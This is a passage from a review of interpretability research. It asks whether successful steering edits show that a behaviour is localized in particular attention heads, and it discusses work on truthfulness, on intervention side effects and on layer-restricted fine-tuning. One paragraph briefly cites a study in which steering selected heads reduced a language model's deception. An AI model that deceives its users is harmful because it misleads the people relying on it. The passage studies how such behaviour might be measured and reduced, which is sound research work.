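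Successful edits are also weak evidence that researchers have found the right components. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using Alpaca-7B and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. An earlier method had selected 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads because their outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. Steering those heads made the model more truthful, and steering 16 random heads the same way had much less effect.

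Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed steering direction with the best edit they could train for each group of heads. Random groups often did as well as the selected heads, and about as well as an edit that could use every head. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five worked just as well. The selected heads kept a small advantage only when the test compared the probabilities of fixed answers. They point out that a model can assign a higher probability to a true answer than to a false one and still write neither. This is another reason to be careful when J is the probability of a given sentence.

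This experiment makes steering a weaker check on patching scores. It does not show that the scores are wrong, because the earlier method chose its heads with a classifier rather than by patching. Merrill and Srivastava compared their steering with no steering and with a shuffled direction, but not with the best edit at other heads. The fall in deception therefore shows that the selected heads can influence deception, but steering other heads might have reduced it as much.

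A small trial of an intervention may guide repair better than locating information inside the model. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) tried to predict the effects of strengthening a steering intervention, including damage to related knowledge. Information about where a fact was located added little to the predictions. The response to a weak version of the same intervention predicted the effects much better, and using that response to choose interventions reduced the damage compared with always using the same one.

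*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tested repair more directly, on models acting as agents. It used people's corrections of the agents' mistakes to train two versions of each model. In one version, training could change only the layers that a causal search had picked out, while the other had no such restriction. The restricted version was sometimes better. The paper also proposed two rules for predicting when it would be, one of them based on how deep the located layers were, but both rules failed on new cases.
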